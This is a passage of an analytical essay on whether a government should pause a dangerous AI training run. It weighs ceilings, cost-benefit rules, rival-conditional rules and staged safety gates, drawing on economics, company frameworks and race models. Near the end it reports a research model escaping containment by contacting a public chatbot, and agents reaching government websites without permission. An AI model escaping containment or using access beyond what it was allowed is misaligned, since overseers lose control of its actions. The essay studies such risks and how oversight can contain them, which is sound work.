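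Suppose the example run's 2% is an average: there is a 90% chance that the model is sound and carries no risk, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw that carries a 20% risk. If tests during the pause could show which kind of model it was, the state could finish a sound one and repair or drop a flawed one. An official who uses only the average leaves out the value of that information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this as a common error in cost-benefit analysis and show that ignoring future information biases the decision towards acting at once.

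The OECD points out that waiting has no such value if the state can't learn anything from it. The case for waiting is also weaker if the state can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill to find out what is there. Some dangerous traits may appear only with further training, which would be a reason to continue a little way. Pausing could also be an irreversible mistake, because the state may be unable to recover a lost lead.

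More powerful technology isn't necessarily a reason to hurry, however. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, their model implies that society should adopt the technology more slowly when progress is faster, whereas a defence ministry would tend to conclude that it should adopt it more quickly.

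### Economic growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the same method in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to weigh extinction against economic growth, a much larger benefit than a weapon. He first supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person. The expected loss from one more year of AI is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of annual consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so continuing is worthwhile. People value life more highly as they get richer, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

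How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If the value of extra money falls faster, at a rate economists often assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should never start, because 2% × 6 is 12%, more than the gain.

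In Jones's second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI. Growth then rises from 2% to 10% a year, or consumption becomes infinite immediately. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. The parameter γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, and a higher γ makes people more cautious.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
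|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because extra consumption soon adds almost nothing to people's well-being. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. If AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the years gained would directly offset the years at risk. Giving more weight to the future widens the gap between the risks justified by wealth and by longer life. With infinite consumption and γ at 3, the acceptable risk falls below 1% if AI only makes people rich, but rises above 90% if it also halves the death rate.

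The example run's 2% would pass Jones's growth test with γ at 2 and narrowly fail it with γ at 3. But the benefit in his models is prosperity for everyone, which a better weapon doesn't provide. His models also have no rival, and they compare adopting AI with never adopting it, whereas a six-month pause gives up only six months of the benefits. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work is still reducing the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that some pauses were worthwhile.

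Jones (2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*) assumes that someone will build the AI and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction, of which spending can remove at most half. He calculates that the United States should then spend 15.8% of its GDP on reducing the risk every year for a decade, even if it places no value on future generations. The average over 10 million simulations with varied assumptions is 8.1%. In a third of them the best amount is zero, usually because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

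That model also leaves out rivals, and spending on safety doesn't make the country lose its lead. But its dollar values can go into the break-even calculation. If L is $10 million per citizen and the ratio is 24, finishing now is right only if losing the lead would cost more than about $417,000 per person, or nearly five years of US output. Using the value of a single life for the end of a whole society is a stretch. Jones notes that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which would make L even larger.

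### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) accepts much higher risks than Jones usually does, because the benefit he considers is a very long life. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people who are already alive, and assumes they have an average of 40 years left. He supposes superintelligent medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

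The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, but a government halfway through a run has other choices, so Bostrom's timing models are more useful here. In the simplest one, safety work reduces the risk while people go on dying of ordinary causes, and the best time to launch is when those deaths begin to outweigh further gains in safety. If the risk starts at 2% and falls fourfold in six months, as in the example run, the best wait under his formula is a little over three and a half months. Even waiting the full six months is better than launching at once. On these numbers the paper supports a pause, although the mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent.

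Based on his later models, Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the system is finished, then pausing for months, or perhaps a few years, before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. This plan assumes that the developers can finish and study the system without losing control of it, which is one of the things in doubt in a dangerous training run.

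Bostrom also leaves out V. He likes a leading developer using some of its lead for precautions, partly because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he doesn't estimate how bad that would be. A secret model that finds flaws in enemy software wouldn't cure ageing, so a defence ministry can't count the 1,400 years as a benefit of its run. He warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, with more destructive uses and less democratic oversight. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

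### Objections to the numbers

If L includes everyone who might ever live, it becomes so large that no military loss can matter, and calculating seems pointless. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments can't base policy on this reasoning because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They also think the reasoning is unnecessary, since standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. A government can keep L finite by counting only the living, as in the calculation with 8 billion deaths.

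If L is enormous, the state should choose whichever option has the lowest total risk of catastrophe, which isn't always a pause. On the example run's original figures, that option is pausing, but in three rows of the sensitivity table it is finishing now. The decision would then depend on a difference of less than one percentage point between two uncertain estimates. V could become enormous too, if defeat might also lead to a permanent catastrophe.

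A state might also set L too low by ignoring foreigners. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a US government that counted only its own citizens would leave out about 96% of the deaths. The 2023 US guidance on regulatory analysis allowed agencies to count some effects on people abroad, but the White House rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025). A participant in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said that voters and governments generally care little about people in other countries. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors should accept even more.

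A government that counted only American deaths could justify finishing the example run now if losing the lead would be as bad as 14 million deaths, rather than the 330 million required when deaths worldwide count. Fourteen million is still roughly ten times the number of Americans who have died in all the country's wars. The threshold is therefore high even for a government that counts only Americans, but it is much lower than it should be, because foreigners' deaths matter just as much.

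Defenders of a ceiling fear that people who want the run will exaggerate V, and this objection is harder to answer. A state that puts L at 30 times V would change its decision if its estimate of V doubled. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how to regulate a technology when whoever steers it may ignore the harm to others or gain more than a fair share of the benefits. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can scale up in a given period. This is closer to a ceiling than to letting the programme calculate for itself whether the gain justifies the risk.

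Defenders of the cost-benefit rule can reply that the break-even ratio makes exaggeration easier to spot. Officials can say that a run is vital to national security without committing themselves to anything. They would find it harder to tell a legislature that losing the lead would be as bad as 330 million deaths, because its members will ask how the rival would cause that much harm. The government could also have analysts with no stake in the run estimate V before it begins. But none of this helps if officials can keep the figure secret.

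## Third position: continue if a rival would otherwise get there first

Under the rival-conditional rule, a government may continue a run unless stopping would reduce the total risk of catastrophe. The rule doesn't use V, the harm of losing the lead, so a government that distrusts its own estimate of V can still follow it. Supporters point out that a state can cancel its own run but not anyone else's. If it stops and a less careful state finishes instead, the neutral bystanders whom defenders of a ceiling were worried about are in more danger than before. If the other state is also hostile, the citizens of the state that stopped have a further reason to regret the decision.

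### Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, published one of the best-known early statements of this argument in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will dominate everyone else militarily. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000 Iraqi soldiers. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and could even let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they were used.

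He expects China to compete, because it builds power stations much faster than the United States and could steal algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American laboratories. He also fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently through robotic police and soldiers that would never rebel. On this view, if a country stops its run, a rival may still cause an accident and may also establish a permanent tyranny.

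Aschenbrenner also takes the accident seriously. He writes that the United States might have to delay by, say, six months at a critical moment to make sure it can control its systems, the same length as the pause in the example run. A country two years ahead could do this by "cashing in" part of its lead, but one only two months ahead would have no margin and would race. He dismisses a safety treaty as fanciful while the race is close, because either side could gain a decisive edge by secretly breaking it. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win.

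So his argument supports getting far enough ahead to pause, which is more demanding than never stopping. He also had money at stake. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted at the time that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

Politicians tend to use a cruder version. On 21 May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an order on AI oversight, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Less than two weeks later he signed an order that made government vetting voluntary, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. His remark treats the lead as something to protect for its own sake. The rival-conditional rule is stricter because an official who uses it has to show that a delay would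 increase the total risk, and a short review of a model might well reduce that risk.

### The competitor clauses in company frameworks

AI companies face the same problem with one another, and two of them have written versions of the rule into their safety frameworks.

OpenAI's version, in the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, lets the company lower its safeguards against a dangerous capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI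 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the critical level for cyber ability.

Anthropic used to have something closer to a ceiling on risk, though without a number. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

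Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs but doesn't promise to adopt all of them alone.

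In the policy, "marginal risk analysis" is the argument that a company's own systems add little to a danger that other developers would create anyway. If Anthropic relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can normally approve a risk report themselves, but if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it as well.

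Anthropic still promises to delay in two circumstances, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also remains free to pause at any other time.

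The two companies treat missing information in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has weaker ones. Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are well behind or equally careful, and it admits that it will often lack that evidence. A government usually knows even less about a secret foreign programme, so its decision may depend mostly on the rule's default for missing information. It would keep its precautions under OpenAI's approach but be free to continue under Anthropic's.

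People disagree about how much Anthropic changed. Holden Karnofsky, defending the new policy in a personal capacity, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the essay replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change. The commenter is right about the promise's value to outsiders, since a competitor or a regulator can rely on it much less, but a written condition at least lets them ask whether the company has met it.

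In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Taken literally, that commitment holds whatever competitors do.

### The rule applied to the example run

Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if the programme finishes now, *b* its risk after a pause, *c* the rival's risk, and *q* the chance that the rival finishes first during the pause. The rule permits the programme to finish now if:

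*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *b* ≥ *a*

This is the cost-benefit calculation with V set to zero and the rival's risk included. In the example run, the left-hand side is still 1.375%, which is less than 2%, so the programme must pause.

People who cite a rival to justify a run usually compare finishing it with giving it up for good. That comparison is 4% against 2%, so the rule permits the run. The comparison is misleading because it leaves out the pause, which is safer than either option.

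The formula can also be solved for *q*, to find how likely the rival must be to finish first before the programme may skip the pause:

*q* ≥ (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*c* − *b*) = (2 − 0.5) ÷ (4 − 0.5), or about 43%

This threshold depends heavily on how careless the rival is.

| Rival's risk of catastrophe | The programme may finish now if the rival's chance of finishing first is at least |
|---|---|
| 2% | 100% |
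| 3% | 60% |
| 4% | 43% |
| 6.5% | 25% |
| 8% | 20% |

If the rival would be only as careless as the programme would be by finishing now, there is almost never a reason to skip the pause. The programme would definitely be taking a 2% risk to prevent the rival from possibly taking the same risk.

Even when a six-month pause fails the rule, a shorter one may satisfy it. Suppose the rival's chance of finishing first rises steadily to 50% after six months. A six-month pause then leaves a total risk of 2.25%, compared with 2% for finishing now. After three months, the rival's chance is only 25%. If safety work in that time halves the programme's own risk to 1%, a three-month pause leaves a total risk of 1.75%. An official who says there is no time to pause should therefore have to show that no length of pause would lower the total risk.

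Accounting for Aschenbrenner's fear of tyranny makes the rule more permissive. A government might regard permanent rule by a hostile dictator as a catastrophe too, and add its probability to the rival's 4%. In the example run, adding 2.5 percentage points raises the rival's figure to 6.5%, which is enough to reverse the decision. Few officials could say with confidence whether the right amount to add was 1 or 5 points. The addition also brings much of V back into the calculation, as part of the probability of catastrophe.

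Like the example run, the formula assumes that only the first run to finish matters. If both sides eventually finish and their risks are independent, the total risk is about 5.9% if the state finishes now and about 4.5% if it pauses first, so there is no longer a reason to hurry. The argument for continuing therefore works only if the winner can stop the loser, or at least persuade it to be more careful. Aschenbrenner assumes this, since he expects the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on other countries.

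### When both sides follow the rule

The rule shouldn't produce a race if both states follow it and agree on the facts. A state may skip the pause only if its rival is at least as careless as itself, and two states can't each be more careless than the other, so at most one could skip it.

But each state knows its own precautions and has to guess at the other's. Suppose that each runs a 2% risk but believes that the other runs 4%. Each expects that pausing for safety work would cut its own risk to 0.5% but give the other a 50% chance of finishing first. Both calculate that pausing would leave a total risk of 2.25%, so both continue at 2%. If both had paused, the risk would have been 0.5%. If only one had paused, it would have been 1.25%, because the other's risk was 2% rather than the assumed 4%.

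The states might also race without being mistaken about safety, because each hates the idea of the other winning. Most game theory on the subject deals with this case, in which the players pursue their own interests and don't try to minimise the total risk.

#### Racing to the Precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

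Take two teams that know each other's skill, with one ahead by an amount *d*. The leader would like to be as safe as possible without being overtaken. If it chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, for a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If the follower lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers to let the leader win as long as:

*s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*

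With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6. When the teams are tied, neither takes any precautions.

This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives the leader room for safety precautions. But advice to get further ahead can't work for both sides. The follower has the same reason to want a lead, and by catching up it takes away that room.

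Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams and better information can both increase the danger. Teams that know they are almost level cut their precautions to almost nothing, while teams that don't know where they stand have less reason to. But the model's payoffs make the race look especially grim. With full enmity, a team considers a disaster no worse than a safe victory by its rival, and hardly any government would view human extinction that way.

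#### Root's sequence of games

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the US research organisation RAND, Philip Root (2026) applies game theory to the United States and China. Root starts with a single prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. In Root's version, the two countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but self-interest leads each to sabotage the other.

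Root then adds complications. AGI may produce "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance, the countries may play the game repeatedly, and either may strike first to prevent the other from succeeding. Each makes competition worse, even repeated play, which in many games helps players cooperate because each can punish the other later for cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only in the last version, where the countries also face a growing risk of misuse, proliferation or AI that doesn't do what its makers intended. Root concludes that these shared dangers could create the conditions for cooperation to stop the technology spreading.

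#### When a moratorium serves both states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad the shared danger must be. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for maximum safety. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. The chance of losing control is 15% for a winner that raced, based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero for a winner that paused.

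In the harshest version, the states are equally capable, losing safely is worth nothing (*W* = 1), and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. Each state wins half the time if both make the same choice. A state that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time.

If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses has an expected payoff of 0.5. If it races instead, its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), because it wins safely 85% of the time and causes a catastrophe otherwise. Pausing is better once *C* exceeds about 1.6.

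If the rival races, a state that pauses wins only 18% of the time and still faces a 15% chance of catastrophe whenever the rival wins. It should pause anyway if *C* exceeds about 8.9, because the wins it concedes are then worth less to it than the safety it adds when it does win.

Between those figures, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so either a mutual pause or a race would last if both states expected it to. The thresholds, which follow from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, fall if the winner's advantage is smaller or the technology is more uncertain.

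| Equally capable states | Both race if *C* is below | Either outcome can last | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full winner's advantage, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Full winner's advantage, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

Suppose instead that one state has a clear lead and would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, with the other assumptions as in the top row. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, because racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Above 3.6, both pause. A lead therefore makes a mutual pause easier to reach than it is between equals, but in the lower range the leader's caution gives the follower its best chance of winning.

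*C* is close to the ratio of L to V in the cost-benefit rule. A state that considers a catastrophe 30 times as bad as losing the lead would pause in every row of the table, whatever its rival did. This encouraging result depends on the 15% risk. If racing brought the same gain in speed for a risk of only 2%, as in the example run, the top row's thresholds would rise to about 18 and 84, and the same state would pause only if it trusted its rival to pause as well. Roussel and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that a small cut in safety brings only a small gain in speed, so their formulas give thresholds of about 3.5 and 4.4 at a 2% risk. The conclusion therefore depends on how much speed a national programme would gain by skipping precautions, which nobody has measured.

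Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, also argue that governments increasingly see losing control as very harmful. They cite the institute's 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates Trump's return to office, after which he repealed many of his predecessor's AI rules. His remark in May 2026 suggests that the US government, at least, was still thinking mainly about the lead.

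### Do states exaggerate the rival?

The rule requires estimates of the rival's chance of finishing first and its risk of causing a catastrophe, and critics argue that officials will tend to overestimate both. Officials see their own side's safety work in detail and very little of the rival's. Intelligence agencies get more blame for missing a threat than for overstating one, and everyone who wants the run to continue benefits when the rival looks dangerous. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead.

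Aschenbrenner shows this habit when he says that the United States must assume it will face an all-out Chinese effort, while admitting that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend. That assumption may be sensible for deciding how well to guard a laboratory, but it is a much worse reason to skip safety work, because acting on it would itself create danger.

The errors don't have to be large to change the decision. In the example run, an official who puts the rival's risk at 5% instead of the true 4%, and its chance of finishing first at 35% instead of 25%, calculates that the total risk after a pause would be 2.075%. The programme may then finish at once, although on the true figures it should pause.

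Supporters can reply that states also underestimate their rivals. In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Supporters add that being too suspicious of a rival is the easier mistake to put right, because a country may not recover from losing the race.

On the risk of catastrophe alone, though, the two mistakes are about equally bad. Pausing when the rival was certain to win raises the risk by two percentage points, from 2% to 4%. Hurrying when the rival had no chance raises it by one and a half, from 0.5% to 2%. Assuming the worst about a rival is therefore not clearly the cautious choice. To make a firm case for hurrying, a supporter has to argue that defeat would be terrible in itself, which means estimating V again.

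A government could instead borrow OpenAI's requirement and skip precautions only after confirming that the rival is going ahead with weaker ones. This would remove many of the excuses for skipping them, but confirmation might come too late, since a rival can hide a training run more easily than a product. Better intelligence would help if it showed that the rival was careful or far behind. If it showed that the two were level, the model in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that both would cut their precautions further. A state might therefore gain more from learning how careful its rival is than exactly how close it is.

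## Fourth position: continue in stages, on evidence of control

Under staged approval, officials make a series of smaller decisions at gates. A gate is a point, chosen in advance, at which the run stops unless the developers have produced specified evidence and reviewers have accepted it. With a ceiling, a cost-benefit rule or a comparison with the rival, officials instead decide on the whole run at once, using whatever estimates they have that day.

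The main argument for gates is that developers learn a great deal during a run. Halfway through, they can test a real model, and a little later they can test a better one and see whether their last forecast was right. If an approval covers only the next tenth of the run, they need to forecast only that far ahead, and they can stop at the next checkpoint if the forecast turns out wrong.

Supporters also want to shift the burden of proof. If a programme may continue until someone shows that its model is dangerous, a team that runs few tests will find few reasons to stop. With gates, the run stops unless there is evidence of control, so the people who want the model have a reason to pay for the tests.

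Companies already use part of this idea. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that nine companies' policies include capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards.

### The proposal for a centralised project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse sets out a detailed version for a project run by the US government. The technical teams would have to satisfy a board at four kinds of checkpoint:

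- before pretraining begins
- after pretraining, before the later phases of training
- before the project's own staff use the model
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint the teams would present a safety case, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. If the teams couldn't make the case, the project would not move past that checkpoint, whether the model was unsafe or researchers didn't yet know how to show that it was safe.

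Civilians would lead the board, its members would be technical experts, and Congress would give it the legal power to refuse. That is more power than similar bodies usually have. The US Energy Department, for example, must respond to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's recommendations but needn't accept them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety and leave diplomacy and military use to others, but admits that fear of a rival could still affect how much risk board members tolerate.

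Before every checkpoint, a separate team would estimate the probability of each kind of disaster. This would be the team's only job, since people who manage a risk may be tempted to skew their estimates of it. Auditors would look for weaknesses in the safety work.

Any member of the technical staff could also stop the run between checkpoints. The order would go through one designated person, kept away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Whoever stopped the run would have to justify the decision within about an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to halt the production line. A spy or a disgruntled employee could abuse the power to stop the run, but a false alarm would delay the project only briefly.

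### What would count as evidence

A safety case applies only to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A model might be safe enough for another week of training on isolated machines but not for use on a military network.

A government that adopts gates also has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, or the reviewers will have to invent a limit during the review. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the US nuclear regulator, which expects designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

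*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that developers could make for a model's safety. The first is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, and the third is that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. For much more powerful systems, a fourth argument might rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have proved credible.

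A weapons programme can't rely on the argument from inability for long, because it is trying to build a model that can do great harm. During training it will have to depend mostly on controls. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that developers can't yet rely on alignment (a model's tendency to behave as they intend) alone.

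Developers may be able to train a very advanced model before anyone can write a watertight safety case for it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and, for now, recommends less complete documentation. A government that insisted on the full standard today might stop every frontier run. If it accepts less, it should specify the lower standard before the run. Otherwise, whatever document the team can finish in time will count as evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that governments might use safety cases to check whether companies comply with regulation, but in a national programme the government would be checking itself.

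### A gate procedure for a national programme

The procedure below combines Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints with some of OpenAI's practices. The 10% step is only an illustration.

| Trigger | Evidence required | Who reviews it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run is about to start | Forecast of the model's abilities, containment plan, safety case for the first stage | Risk team, then the board | The run doesn't start |
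| Computing power used has grown by 10% | Tests of the latest checkpoint, new risk estimate for the next step and for the rest of the run | Risk team, then the board | The run stops at the checkpoint |
| The model reaches a set score on a dangerous ability, or testers can't rule that ability out | Proof that the safeguards for that ability work | Auditors, then the board | Training stops, and only safety tests continue |
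| The model does something serious that nobody authorised | Explanation of the cause, tested repair, search for the same fault elsewhere | Auditors and outside experts, then the board | The run stays stopped |
| Staff want to use the model or give it more access | Safety case for that use, emergency plan | Auditors, then the board | The model stays in isolation |

The capability gate applies before testers are certain of a model's abilities, because confirming them takes time. OpenAI imposed its strictest security on Astra in August, before it had confirmed that the model was at the critical level for cyber ability. OpenAI describes a model at that level as one that, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

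The spacing of the computing gates also matters. If a rule requires tests each time the computing power used doubles, a run that has used half its planned total would not reach another gate until it finished. Requiring tests at every 10% increase would give it seven more gates before then.

The programme should write the conditions for resuming before the run begins, while nobody knows which fault will stop it. After an incident, the developers should have to explain the cause and repair it, and people who didn't design the repair should test it. The new risk estimate must then be below the limit. A date shouldn't be among the conditions, because a team that knew the run would restart after thirty days could wait without repairing the fault.

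The conditions should also cover news that the rival is about to finish. Such news could justify an urgent board meeting, but if it were enough to restart the run, the programme would in effect be following a rival-conditional rule.

A state could resume work in stages. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its suspended work item by item and gave safety research priority when it moved work to more secure systems. A national programme could do the same, so that halting training doesn't also halt the research needed to resume it.

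### OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI meant to keep offline sent questions to a public chatbot while working on a search task. The company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

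In August, OpenAI had already told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. An unauthorised internet connection would seem to warrant such an alert, yet the run went on for about two and a half hours. A national programme would therefore need to practise stopping runs as well as write rules for when to stop them.

OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Kahn also noted that the escape came after August's security improvements, which suggests that they were insufficient.

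Before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI added two independent layers of blocks. It did not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, and instead planned a new run with further work on alignment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the stronger containment.

OpenAI did stop and set conditions for resuming, but it announced them after the escape and decided for itself when it had met them. It published its first guidelines for training safety cases on 28 September, three days before it resumed, and was still working on a framework to codify them.

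The reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* came in November. OpenAI now handles a model in three stages, research, use by staff and release to customers, and assesses the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 reported that the internal advisory group may examine these decisions and that a board committee oversees them. During training, the system now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. None of the reviews takes place during training, so a national programme would still need gates within the run.

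OpenAI has also given some outsiders access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will evaluate its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

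The September pause is good evidence that a leading developer can stop frontier training, repair a fault and restart within two weeks. OpenAI was also willing to pause in August without a matching pause from its main competitor. Anthropic maintained at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

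OpenAI's 11-day pause is much weaker evidence about a state that fears a military rival. If the rival's chance of finishing first in the example run rises steadily to 25% over six months, it would reach only about 1.5% in 11 days. OpenAI was also under pressure to stop, because it faced a Senate investigation and its agents had accessed government websites without permission. A secret military programme might face no such pressure. OpenAI's engineers also had a specific gap to close, whereas a model with bad aims could take far longer to fix, if anyone could fix it at all.

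### The example run at its halfway point

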